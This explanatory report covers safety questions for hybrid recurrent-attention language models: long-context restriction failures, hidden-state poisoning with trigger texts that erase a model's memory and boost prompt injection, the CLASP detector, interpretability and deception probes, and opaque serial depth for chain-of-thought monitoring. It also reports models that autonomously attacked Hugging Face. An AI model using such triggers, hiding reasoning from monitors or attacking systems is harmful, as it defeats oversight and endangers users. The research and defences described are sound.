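MiniMax had trouble with this kind of reasoning in its first large hybrid, MiniMax-Text-01, which alternated Lightning Attention with full attention. *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, by Sun, the lead of M2's pretraining, reports that the hybrid looked as good as full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, including MMLU, MATH and the long-context test LongBench. MiniMax's smaller hybrids had looked equally good. At a larger scale, the hybrid showed clear deficits in complex multi-hop reasoning.

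The team then built proxy metrics, cheaper tests meant to track the weakness, and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on those as well. Sun still had doubts, because nobody had checked whether the proxies would still predict real performance at an even larger scale, or whether the model had other weaknesses that no test covered. Neither Sun's account nor *The MiniMax-M2 Series* gives scores for the multi-hop deficit, so outsiders can't judge its size.

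In June 2025 MiniMax nevertheless released a second hybrid, M1, which kept its predecessor's design and 456 billion parameters, according to systems-analysis.ru. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that the model scored 86.0 percent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, which put it second among open-weight models. On a test of tool-using agents, it beat all the others. MiniMax was about to abandon the design, but readers could not have predicted that from these results.

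M2 followed in October 2025 with full attention in all 62 layers, partly for practical reasons. Linear attention was far more sensitive to rounding than full attention, which made it harder to store recurrent states at low precision. Serving software also lacked good ways to reuse the state for conversations that begin with the same text. Raschka notes that these are constraints of current software and don't count against recurrent layers themselves.

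MiniMax also tried a design for M2 that needs less compute, in which some layers attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens. Information can still travel beyond the window because each layer can pass on what the one below it gathered. With a window of w tokens, l layers can reach back l × w tokens (*Sliding-window beats linear attention*, 2026). The team converted a model that had begun with full attention, then trained it further on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. The last four rows of the table show results after instruction tuning.

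| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window mix |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER, common words, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, common words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translation into English from a language taught in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| IFBench, following instructions | 23.1 | 27.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 54.7 | 50.2 |
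| τ²-Bench, retail customer service | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| τ²-Bench, telecom customer service | 32.5 | 21.0 |

The customer-service rows are the closest to a safety test, because the agent has to follow company policy while helping a customer. The sliding-window mix did better in one business and much worse in the other.

MiniMax did not test recurrent layers here, although these numbers are often read as evidence against them. VentureBeat called the results definitive for both linear and windowed attention, and *Trouble in LA LA Land* (Scholak, 2025), a defence of hybrids, says that the converted model used Lightning Attention. A recurrent state keeps a faded, blended trace of distant tokens, which a window cuts off completely. Sun's explanation is that the attention heads that look up earlier text form early in pretraining, and later training can hardly shift their function elsewhere. A model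 trained with windows or recurrent layers from the start might have distributed that function differently from the converted model.

### The case for hybrids

Within days of Sun's account, Moonshot published a contrary result. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Wu et al., 2025) reports that a hybrid with Kimi Delta Attention outperformed full attention in fair comparisons on short contexts, long contexts and reinforcement learning. The hybrid used three recurrent layers for each full-attention layer, which cut the cache by 75 percent. Scholak points out that the model had only 48 billion parameters, about a fifth of M2's size, and MiniMax's deficit had appeared only at scale.

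Part of that objection no longer holds after Kimi K3. It follows almost the same layer pattern at 12 times the size of M2 and was the strongest open-weight model at its release. The update rule may partly explain the different outcomes, since MiniMax's Lightning Attention could not erase old associations or adjust its decay to the text. In Moonshot's tests on three synthetic memory tasks, Mamba-2, which also lacks an erase step, scored zero by 1,024 tokens, while Kimi Delta Attention matched or beat Gated DeltaNet throughout.

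K3 has no full-attention version to compare it with. Kimi credits its new architecture and training together with a 2.5-fold gain in scaling efficiency over K2, so how much the recurrent layers helped or hurt can't be separated from the other changes. The evidence on K3's long-context ability is also indirect. The model did not need its distant context to do well on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, where it scored 90.4 with a full window of one million tokens and 91.2 when software condensed the conversation at 300,000 tokens.

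K3 has one weakness that looks like a memory failure. Its output may become highly unstable if the surrounding software drops its earlier reasoning from the conversation. Moonshot attributes this to training, in which K3 always saw its full reasoning history. Results from M2 support that explanation, because M2 has no recurrent layers and also did worse on agent tasks when MiniMax removed its earlier reasoning.

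### Testing for differences that benchmarks miss

MiniMax's history is a reason for caution about carrying safety results over from dense models to hybrids. Two designs scored equally on the standard tests but behaved differently on harder tasks. As with sparse attention, two models could refuse short, separate requests at the same rate and still behave very differently as agents that received their restrictions half a million tokens earlier.

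*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes the same problem in a 125-billion-parameter model that combines Gated DeltaNet with sparse attention. Some design choices looked equivalent on pretraining metrics but performed differently in late-stage evaluation. The Qwen team calls evaluation its tightest bottleneck and says it lacks a mid-sized test that takes little compute and reliably predicts how designs will rank after post-training.

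A more demanding safety test would put a restriction at the start of the context and vary its distance from the request, the number of similar rules in between, and the number of facts the model has to combine. The case of Dana and the salary list would make a good test item, because a model might recall the rule and the email perfectly when asked about each and still hand over the list. Testers should also use the finished model, since MiniMax's long-context gap widened after instruction tuning. They should store the recurrent state at the same numerical precision as the service they are assessing, because some K3 software uses 16 bits per number and some uses 32.

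### Hidden-state poisoning

The forgetting described so far has been accidental. In *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) asked whether an attacker could use a short piece of text to make the model forget what it had read before.

In theory, a short sequence of tokens can erase the state because the tokens control how much of it decays. If each token keeps at most 30 percent of the state, six tokens leave less than a thousandth of the earlier contents, and the last one can write something large in their place. A pure Mamba model has no cache from which to recover the lost contents. A search for six-token sequences that erase the first layer's state found one that left nearly the same state whether or not a text came before it, with a cosine similarity of 0.997.

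The main experiment used a retrieval test based on 120 research paper abstracts, with two true-or-false questions about each. The model read a target abstract, then one of seven short trigger texts or none, then six other abstracts, and finally the questions. The score is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers.

Mamba-2.8b scored 0.242 without a trigger and 0.09 on average with one. This was reported as a 62 percent drop, but the score is adjusted for the half of answers that would be right by chance, and accuracy itself fell from about 62 to 55 percent. The effect is small but probably real. Across four versions of the prompt, five of the seven triggers lowered accuracy significantly, by 5 to 8 points. Obeying a request to forget doesn't fully explain the drop, because in a larger set of triggers, one with entirely harmless content lowered accuracy by 5.4 points, compared with 7.5 for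 a matching trigger that mentioned deletion.

The comparison with transformers is weaker than it looks because each transformer tested is a flawed control. Pythia-2.8b has the same size and training data as Mamba-2.8b, and the triggers did not hurt its score. But it scored only 0.033 without triggers, which is close to guessing, so its score could hardly fall. Le Mercier and colleagues therefore added SmolLM3-3B, a transformer that scored 1.0 without triggers and at least 0.98 with any of them. That model has had instruction tuning, which Mamba-2.8b has not, and no instruction-tuned Mamba of similar size was available. So they base their claim about architecture more on the mechanism than on the comparison.

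Hybrids resisted the triggers much better. Jamba-1.7-Mini has 52 billion parameters, and seven eighths of its layers are Mamba layers, yet its score never fell below 0.99 with any of the seven triggers. A single optimised input reduced it to guessing, but the same input also made Pythia, a pure transformer, fail, and the researchers suspect the failure isn't specific to recurrent memory. Three instruction-tuned transformers resisted that input. Nemotron 3 Nano, a hybrid built on Mamba-2, scored 0.892 without a trigger. Its score rose with six of the seven triggers, in some cases only slightly, and fell to 0.683 with the last.

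The main evidence that poisoning matters for hybrids comes from prompt injection tests on three tasks, which compared a plain injected instruction with one placed after trigger-like text. The table gives the attack's average success, where 1 is complete success.

| Model | Design | Injection alone | With trigger-like text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | Hybrid | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dense | 0.40 | 0.51 |
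| Llama-3.3-70B | Dense | 0.27 | 0.17 |

Le Mercier and colleagues take Jamba's larger increase as a sign that the text corrupted its recurrent state, but their own breakdown of the text leaves some doubt. One part, used alone, raised the attack's success by a factor of about 1.46 in both Jamba and the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which has no recurrent state to corrupt. The combined text failed against that Llama because another part made the model more resistant. Differences in training could explain much of this pattern. Researchers could test this by restoring Jamba's recurrent state to what it was before the trigger and checking whether the injection still succeeded as often.

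### The CLASP defence

The same group built a detector, which Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder (2026) describe in *CLASP*. It scans documents before any language model acts on them, and it makes use of a side effect of the attack, since trigger texts cause unusual spikes in the outputs of Mamba's layers. It works like this:

1. Run the document through a separate Mamba model and record the outputs of 26 of its 64 layers at every token.
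2. Reduce each token's outputs to 409 numbers. Of these, 45 track particular output dimensions that triggers tend to activate, and the rest are summary statistics such as the mean and the maximum.
3. Give these numbers, or the 200 most informative ones, to a classifier made of decision trees, which estimates the probability that the token belongs to an attack.
4. Flag the document if any token's probability exceeds a threshold.

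The setting was a company that used a language model to screen job applicants. The researchers took 2,483 résumés and made three versions of each. One was clean, one contained one or two of 15 triggers, and one contained harmless text of similar form in the same positions. The third version kept the classifier from learning that all inserted text is suspicious. The classifier also evaluated each token separately, so it couldn't memorise whole triggers.

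The results depend heavily on how new the attack is to the classifier. For whole documents, F1 was 99.3 percent when the classifier had trained on all 15 triggers and 96.9 percent when it had never seen the trigger being tested. With the triggers sorted into three groups of similar structure and one whole group held out at a time, F1 was 94.3, 98.3 and 82.2 percent.

The last figure would be a problem in practice, because a third of the test documents contained an attack, whereas few real applicants would send one. Suppose 100 of 10,000 résumés contain an attack. At the error rates for known triggers, CLASP would catch 99 of them and wrongly flag about 40 honest applicants. At the rates for the hardest group, it would catch 83 and wrongly flag about 900. Half of the harmless test documents contained text that imitated an attack, so the real number of false alarms could be lower. But the researchers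 picked the best threshold for each test, which a company facing an unknown attack could not do.

The most common false alarms involved semicolons, dashes and the pronoun "I", so the detector may wrongly flag people with certain writing styles more often. Le Mercier and colleagues recommend that a person review every flagged document. They did not test other kinds of documents, or attackers who know about the detector and try to avoid the spikes. They measured only detection, not how many injections against a hybrid model the filter would stop. At 1,032 tokens per second, CLASP is fast enough for a résumé but would need about 16 minutes for a million-token context.

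It is also unclear whether CLASP would protect the hybrids that matter most today. It detects text that disturbs Mamba, but Kimi K3 and Qwen's recent models use delta-rule layers, which a different text might disturb while leaving Mamba's outputs normal. There appears to be no published test of hidden-state poisoning on any of these models. Mamba-2.8b, the model with the clearest effect, is a thousand times smaller than K3 and has no full-attention layers. The delta rule's erase step removes only what lies along one key per token, so an attacker would need many different keys to clear a state that way. The decay step would clear it faster, and K3's minimum retention rate would not prevent this. Anyone with the public weights and enough hardware could test whether any text drives the trained retention rates that low in many heads at once, and whether K3's 24 full-attention layers would then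 recover the lost instruction.

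## Whether interpretability tools carry over to recurrent layers

Researchers have to look inside the model to find out whether a recurrent layer still holds an instruction, but they developed most of their tools on transformers. Many of these tools read or change the residual stream. Probes detect a concept in it, steering vectors push the model towards a behaviour by adding to the stream, and lenses turn it into a prediction of the next token before the last layer has run. Recurrent models also have a residual stream, so these tools need little adaptation.

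Other tools analyze attention patterns, the weights that show which earlier tokens a layer drew on. Recurrent layers don't compute these weights, so about three quarters of the layers in Kimi K3 have no attention patterns.

### Tools that read the residual stream

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) ran the first systematic test of whether interpretability tools carry over to recurrent models. They tested Mamba and RWKV, two recurrent designs without attention layers. They compared a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba with BTLM, a closely matched 3-billion-parameter transformer trained on the same text, and a 7-billion-parameter RWKV with Llama 2 7B, which was trained differently.

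They first tried steering. For each of seven behaviours, such as accepting correction or inventing facts, they calculated an average difference in the residual stream, using the same method as for the refusal direction, and added multiples of it while the model ran. This changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM. Refusal and sycophancy hardly moved in either model, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a refusal direction carries over.

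The next method, the tuned lens, learns a linear map for each layer that converts that layer's residual stream into a prediction of the next token. As in transformers, the predictions improved steadily with depth. Mamba's earliest layers decoded to the current token instead of the next one because Mamba uses the same matrix to read tokens in and write them out, not because it is recurrent.

The last test was the closest to safety monitoring. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and wrongly when it mentioned Bob. They trained probes on easy Alice questions and tested whether the probes could still identify the correct answer on hard Bob questions. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random true answer above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Logistic regression probes averaged 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on BTLM across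 eleven tasks. A detector that flagged activations unlike those on trusted questions did slightly worse on Mamba (0.79) than on BTLM (0.84). These differences point in both directions and come from one pair of models, so they give no evidence that recurrence makes probes less reliable.

### Steering and reading the recurrent state

Recurrent models also have a recurrent state, which transformers lack, and it too can be used for steering. Paulo and colleagues computed the same kind of average difference for this state and steered both Mamba and RWKV by adding it to the state. Combining this with ordinary steering of the residual stream had a slightly larger effect than either method alone, but less than the sum of the two, probably because changing the residual stream already changes the state.

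A change to a recurrent layer's state carries over to later tokens, so it can be made once, whereas ordinary steering adds its vector at every token. Researchers asked RWKV for a story about dogs and, at the last token before the answer, added to its state half the difference between the states for "Use French" and "Write in English". The model wrote the story in French. But such a change fades at a rate set by the layer's retention, so it may not last through a long conversation.

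Reading the recurrent state is harder because an ordinary sparse autoencoder finds features that are vectors, while each token writes a matrix to the state, a value times a key. In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) trained autoencoders whose features have that matrix form. To test a feature, Young replaced one of the model's own writes with it and compared the change in the final prediction with the change caused by deleting the write. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small hybrid, replacement changed the prediction less than deletion did at 92.4 percent of 4,851 positions. In a pure Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters, the figure was 88.1 percent.

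Beating deletion is a weak test, though. In two of the three Qwen layers tested, the median disturbance from the replacement was still more than 70 percent of that from deletion. In the larger Qwen3.5-4B, the replacement beat deletion only 48 percent of the time, no better than chance. When Young retrained the autoencoder with a different random seed, fewer than 1 percent of the individual features reappeared, so researchers can't yet treat them as a stable list of what the state contains.

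Young also derived a formula for how an edit to the state changes the score of a later token:

change in score ≈ G × (w · q) × (v · u)

G is the product of the retention rates since the edit, w and v are the edit's key and value, q is the later token's query, and u is the output vector of the token being scored. An edit therefore affects the score only if it has not faded, the later query matches its key, and its value aligns with the scored token's output vector. The formula predicted the measured changes almost perfectly for eight features in one head of Qwen3.5-0.8B but failed on Qwen3.5-4B and Mamba-2.

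### An attention matrix for a layer without attention

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, showed that researchers can recover something like an attention pattern from a Mamba layer by rewriting its calculation. In the simplest case, where the state is a single number h, the layer does this for each token t:

hₜ = aₜ hₜ₋₁ + bₜ xₜ

yₜ = cₜ hₜ

Here x is the input, y is the output, a is the retention rate, b sets how strongly the token writes, and c sets how the layer reads the state. Substituting each state into the next gives the third output directly in terms of the inputs:

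y₃ = c₃a₃a₂b₁ x₁ + c₃a₃b₂ x₂ + c₃b₃ x₃

The three coefficients play the role of attention weights. Suppose b is 1, 2 and 1 for the three tokens, c is 1, 1 and 2, a₂ is 0.5 and a₃ is 0.1. The full matrix is then:

| | Weight on token 1 | Weight on token 2 | Weight on token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Output 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2 |

With inputs of 3, 1 and 1, the third output is 0.3 + 0.4 + 2 = 2.7, the same as in the recurrent calculation. Unlike softmax weights, these weights can be negative and do not have to add up to one.

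A real Mamba layer has many channels, each with several state numbers, and each number has its own attention matrix. Ali and colleagues estimate that this gives a Mamba layer roughly a thousand times as many matrices as a transformer layer, too many to inspect one by one. The same rewriting works for the delta-rule layers in Kimi K3 and Qwen's models, although each attention weight then depends on a product of matrices that also includes the erase steps. These layers need only one attention matrix per head, but K3 still has 6,624 heads across its recurrent layers.

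The matrix also leaves out much of the layer. Before a token reaches the state, Mamba-1 mixes it with its neighbours and applies a nonlinear function called SiLU, and afterwards it multiplies the result by a gate. *LATIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) includes these steps. It calculates a vector for each earlier token's contribution to the layer's output and uses the vector's size to measure the token's importance.

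SiLU makes an exact split impossible because applying it to a sum gives a different result from applying it to each part and then adding. For example, SiLU(2) is 1.76, but SiLU(1) + SiLU(1) is 1.46. LaTIM still applies SiLU to each part separately, which gave a smaller error than the other approximations Pitorro and Treviso tried. They also retrained a version of Mamba without this SiLU step, which made the split exact.

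LaTIM was tested on a task in which the model copies its input, so each output should depend on a known earlier token. Average precision, which is 1 when the right tokens always rank highest, rose from 0.49 with the plain attention matrix to 0.86 with LaTIM in Mamba-2. In Mamba-1 it rose only from 0.36 to at most 0.47, so even LaTIM often ranked the wrong tokens highly.

### What an implicit attention matrix can show about cause

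The matrix correctly predicts the effect of changing a token's input x while a, b and c stay fixed. In a real model, a, b and c change too, because the layer calculates them from the tokens.

In the example, token 3 adds 2 to the third output, but it also sets a₃ to 0.1, which removes nine tenths of what the state held. With a₃ = 1, the output would have been 9 instead of 2.7. Token 3's largest effect is therefore to reduce the other two tokens' combined contribution by 6.3, and the matrix shows this only as low weights for those tokens.

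In a hidden-state poisoning attack, the matrix would show that an earlier instruction had faded, but it would not identify the text responsible. To identify it, an investigator would have to replace the suspect text and run the model again. Ordinary attention weights have a related weakness, since a token that attracts more attention lowers the softmax weights of all the others. In both kinds of model, the inputs to a later layer already mix information from several tokens, so a weight on one token's position may reflect text that came earlier.

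Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, found a similar gap between a visible signal and its cause. They looked for Mamba-2 heads whose write strength rises sharply at the marker that begins a text. Silencing these heads in a 2.7-billion-parameter model lowered its success at finding a hidden item from 30 out of 30 to 0, which would normally suggest that the heads were the mechanism responsible.

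However, silencing another set of heads, which shared only 13 of 254 with the first, raised the model's prediction loss at least as much. The researchers had used write strength to identify the first set, but changing the write strength itself altered the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while suppressing the same heads' output altered it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. Write strength therefore helped them find heads that mattered, but it was not the reason those heads mattered. In Mamba-1, where each channel has its own write strength, the signal corresponded more closely to the cause.

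### Newer studies of Mamba's internals

Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues used implicit attention to look for places where Mamba loses information (*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, February 2026). In a model with 130 million parameters, layer 20 stood out. They chose the parts of its activations that varied most with the write strength, checked that removing them hurt predictions, and multiplied them by 2 or 5. This raised the model's score on finding a hidden item from 84 to 92 percent without retraining. Across seven models and six benchmarks, the method improved performance by an average of 8.27 percent.

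The gains show that changing these activations helps, but they are weaker evidence that the layer has a narrow bottleneck, because the method amplified 668 of the layer's 768 subspaces (87 percent). The researchers also trained a redesigned model from scratch, and it did better on long texts. But the redesign combined seven changes, including a small amount of sparse attention, so the improvement doesn't confirm their diagnosis of layer 20.

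*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, September 2026) examines whether recurrent models learn the same concepts as transformers. It compares sparse autoencoder features from Mamba-130m and the transformer Pythia-70m on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. For each of Mamba's 12,288 features, it identifies the Pythia feature with the highest Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is.

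Researchers who compared Mamba's features with Pythia's counted 99.98 percent of Mamba's as aligned, but the similarity threshold was only 0.35 and the best score was 0.41. If two features are active equally often, a similarity of 0.41 means they coincide on just 58 percent of their active tokens. The researchers set the threshold after seeing the scores and did not measure how unrelated features would score. Two unrelated features, each active on 52 percent of tokens, would reach 0.35 by chance. Pythia's dictionary also had 32,768 features, which gave each Mamba feature many chances of a good match.

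One of the few poorly matched Mamba features responded to web addresses, school grades and foreign words, while its nearest Pythia feature responded only to times in tables. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba's fixed-size state forces it to combine unrelated things. Mamba's smaller dictionary could have had the same effect, and one pair of features is too little evidence to choose between the two explanations.

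### What happens in hybrid models

In a hybrid, researchers can still read the attention patterns of the full-attention layers, but those patterns don't show what the recurrent layers contribute. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave hybrids a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. In Qwen3.5-9B, one full-attention layer was the first to look up the answer, but the three recurrent layers before it largely determined what it looked for.

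To show this, the researchers ran two prompts with the same list and different questions. They copied the recurrent state of those three layers from one prompt into the other, just before the last token. In 99 percent of cases the model then answered the other prompt's question. Copying the states of two other groups of recurrent layers had no effect. The attention pattern would have shown which pair the model read, but not that the recurrent state had redirected the model to that pair.

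This confirms, at least for a simple task, that a hybrid's full-attention layers depend on its recurrent layers to find information in the cache. It also shows that copying a recurrent state between runs is a practical test, which researchers could use to check whether poisoned text works by corrupting that state, as suggested for Jamba in the previous section.

Larger models are harder to analyse this way. In Qwen3.5-27B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, no single group of recurrent layers could redirect the answer. Transplanting the outputs of several groups together did so in 98 and 75 percent of cases, respectively. Removing those groups left Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy at 100 percent but lowered Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's to 34 percent. Testing one group at a time would have missed the mechanism in both models.

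Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, tested probes and steering on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B acting as an agent that could use tools or ask the user for help. A steering vector for autonomy lowered requests for help from an average of 1.04 to 0.12 per task and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. Residual-stream steering can therefore have large effects in a hybrid mixture-of-experts model.

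Accurate probes did not always give useful steering vectors. Probes for eagerness to use tools and willingness to take risks explained 79 and 80 percent of the variance, respectively. The tool-use vector increased tool use, but the risk-taking vector only made the agent less active. The probes had learned to distinguish prompts written to encourage a trait from prompts written to discourage it, so a probe could score well by recognising the wording.

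Steering also had no significant effect when Yap applied it only while the model was writing its answer, though it worked when applied while the model read the prompt. Yap concludes that the model commits to a course of action while reading and carries the decision forward in its recurrent state. However, the full-attention layers' caches could also carry the decision, and Yap did not test a dense model for comparison, so the effect may not be specific to recurrent layers.

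These models are far smaller than the largest deployed hybrids. Kimi K3 is 80 times the size of the model Yap steered and over 20,000 times the size of Mamba-130m. There appears to be no published test of probes or steering on K3. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues list the transfer of interpretability methods beyond transformers as an open problem.

### Moving a monitoring probe to a hybrid

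Suppose a company monitors a dense coding agent with a linear probe for deception. The software raises an alert if w · h exceeds a threshold, where h is the residual-stream vector at one layer and w is the probe's weights. If the company moves to a hybrid model, it can keep the labelled examples, the training method and most of the software. It has to train new weights and set a new threshold, as it would for another dense model. Sparse autoencoders carry over in the same way. The *Qwen-Scope* release used one training procedure for Qwen3 and for the hybrid Qwen3.5 models, from 2 to 35 billion parameters.

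The choice of layer needs more care. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes extremely large activations that spike just before attention layers, and covers hybrids with up to 397 billion parameters. A threshold or steering strength that suits one layer could therefore be badly wrong for the next. Kimi says that K3 also uses Attention Residuals, which change how information flows between layers. Lenses and steering rely on the residual stream working as a simple running total, so developers would need to check that both still work on K3 before trusting them.

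The company should also test the probe with long conversations. If the agent's recurrent layers have lost a restriction, a probe for "the agent knows this is forbidden" may not raise an alert, because the agent no longer represents the restriction. The test proposed in the previous section, which varies the distance to the restriction, would also show the distance at which alerts stop.

Tools that depend on attention patterns need more rebuilding. A tool that raises an alert when the agent attends to instructions in an untrusted document would cover only K3's 24 full-attention layers. Covering the recurrent layers would require a version of LaTIM for the delta rule and experiments to test for causation. An update can also change the attention patterns in the full-attention layers. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro, released in November, keeps the recurrent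 layers but replaces full attention with sparse attention in all the others.

Monitoring the recurrent state itself would require new tools. K3's state contains about 109 million numbers, so a linear probe on all of it would need as many weights and could easily fit accidental patterns in a few thousand labelled examples. Young's autoencoders each cover one head, and the method already failed on the only head tested in a 4-billion-parameter model. For now, a developer would do better to probe the residual stream after the recurrent layers write to it, although such a probe can miss information in the state that those layers do not read out at the current token.

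## How much reasoning each architecture can leave unwritten

Developers can't yet read a model's recurrent state, but they can read what the model writes. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers run automated monitors over this text to catch plans they would want to stop. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that this can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and final outputs. Chains of thought also help investigators after an incident. In July 2026, several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the company Hugging Face. According to the policy expert Peter Wildeford, reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …*).

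Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only if the model does its important reasoning in the text. The transformer architecture partly ensures this, but some newer designs weaken that protection.

### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argued that a transformer has to write out its reasoning on hard tasks because of how information moves through it. While the model computes one token, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Attention also carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, but each layer reads only what the layers below it computed for those earlier tokens. A result from a high layer can therefore reach a lower layer only if the model writes it down as a token, which then enters the first layer as input.

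Suppose a problem takes 100 calculations, each depending on the one before, and the model needs two layers for each. A model with 61 layers can do about 30 of them before it has to write down an intermediate result. A written token also carries much less information than the vector inside the model, which has thousands of numbers. With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits.

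The argument applies only to reasoning with many dependent steps. A transformer can do a huge number of calculations in parallel without writing anything, and it can complete a short plan within a single token's computation. The architecture also doesn't guarantee that the written reasoning means what it appears to mean. Researchers expect it to be mostly readable because the model learned its words from human writing, but later training could make it less readable.

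### Measuring opaque serial depth

Counting layers is a crude way to measure how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, because layers contain different operations in different models. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind proposed a more exact measure, opaque serial depth, in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break the model's computation into elementary steps that each take at most two numbers as input, and allow any number of steps to run in parallel. Opaque serial depth is the number of steps on the longest path that doesn't pass through something a person could interpret, such as a written token.

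Adding eight numbers, for example, has a depth of three. The first step adds four pairs at once, the second adds the two pairs of results, and the third adds the last pair. A sum of n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up. Wider vectors and longer contexts only make the sums longer, so they add little depth, while every extra layer adds a full set of steps.

Strictly, a model's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. The size limit excludes a giant lookup table, which would be shallow but impossible to build. Nobody can find the shallowest circuit for a large network, so all published figures are upper bounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds by hand, ranging from 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B to 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B. They also published a program that runs in a few seconds and gives bounds about 28 percent higher.

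They left it partly to judgement which parts of a computation count as interpretable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, set a stricter standard at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the control of AI systems. In their version, NLS depth, an output interrupts an opaque path only if it meets three conditions:

- The model learned in pretraining to produce human-understandable material there, such as text or code.
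- The output contains only tokens that got their meaning from that pretraining, with no added symbols or vectors.
- The developer has not changed the model to treat those tokens as a code for some other kind of data.

Some methods feed a weighted mixture of several tokens back into the model in place of a single token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' standard counts this mixture as interpretable, but Sheffield and colleagues' does not. NLS depth is deliberately defined so that ordinary reinforcement learning does not change it, even if the training makes the chain of thought illegible in practice. This lets a developer calculate NLS depth before training begins.

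For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a context of S tokens, NLS depth is roughly

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. Four matrix multiplications in each layer sum over about d numbers: one before attention, one after it, and two in the feed-forward network. Averaging over the context takes ⌈log₂ S⌉ steps. The 17 covers the dot product of query and key, the extra width of the feed-forward network and several small operations. With 61 layers, a width of 7,168 and a context of one million tokens, this gives

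61 × (4 × 13 + 20 + 17) = 61 × 89 = 5,429

Doubling the width would add 244 steps and doubling the context only 61, but doubling the number of layers would add another 5,429.

Figures from different methods can't be compared. Sheffield and colleagues calculate 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, less than half of DeepMind's 4,490 for the same model. The Sheffield method counts any function of two 32-bit numbers as one step, and it runs operations such as normalisation in parallel with others where possible.

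Among open-weight models, NLS depth has risen with roughly the fourth root of active parameters. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, depth will grow about 22 percent a year and double every three to four years.

### Whether experts make a model shallower

Brown-Cohen and colleagues ran their program on a mixture-of-experts model they had designed for the purpose, with 11 billion active and 91 billion total parameters. The program calculated a depth of 4,096 for this model, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, a dense model of similar active size. They took this as a sign that mixture-of-experts models probably have lower depth than dense ones.

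The two models also differ in ways that have nothing to do with experts. The test model has 28 layers, vectors of 2,048 numbers and a context of 512 tokens, while Gemma 3 12B has 48 layers, vectors of 3,840 numbers and a context of 128,000 tokens. DeepMind's hand calculation makes it possible to separate these differences. It gives the depth of one Gemma layer as

45 + 7 log d + 2 log H + log F + 2 log T

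with all logarithms to base 2 and rounded up. H is the size of an attention head's vectors, F is the width of the feed-forward network, and T is the number of tokens the layer attends to. The table applies this formula to Gemma 3 12B with one change at a time and then with all three.

| Change to Gemma 3 12B | Depth, calculated by hand | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,754 | |
| 28 layers instead of 48 | about 5,130 | −41% |
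| Vectors of 2,048 numbers instead of 3,840 | 8,416 | −4% |
| Context of 512 tokens instead of 128,000 | 8,546 | −2% |
| All three | 4,808 | −45% |

The program's figure for Gemma 3 12B is 1.29 times the hand calculation, so a hand-calculated 4,808 would be about 6,200 in the program. The three changes therefore account for roughly 70 percent of the gap between 11,268 and 4,096, and nearly all of that comes from the number of layers.

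Most of the rest could come from normalisation. Gemma rescales its vectors both before and after attention and the feed-forward network, and it also rescales queries and keys. The rescaling of queries and keys and the rescaling after each component take up 48 of the 170 steps in each layer of the altered Gemma. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call their test model "vanilla". If it lacks these extra steps, the expected figure falls to about 4,500, and very little of the difference could be due to the mixture-of-experts layers.

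The structure of an expert layer gives no reason to expect a large effect either. If a developer divides a feed-forward network's active neurons among eight experts, each expert sums over an eighth as many neurons. This saves three steps, but adding up the eight outputs takes three more. In a circuit, the router can score the experts while they run, so it adds few steps or none.

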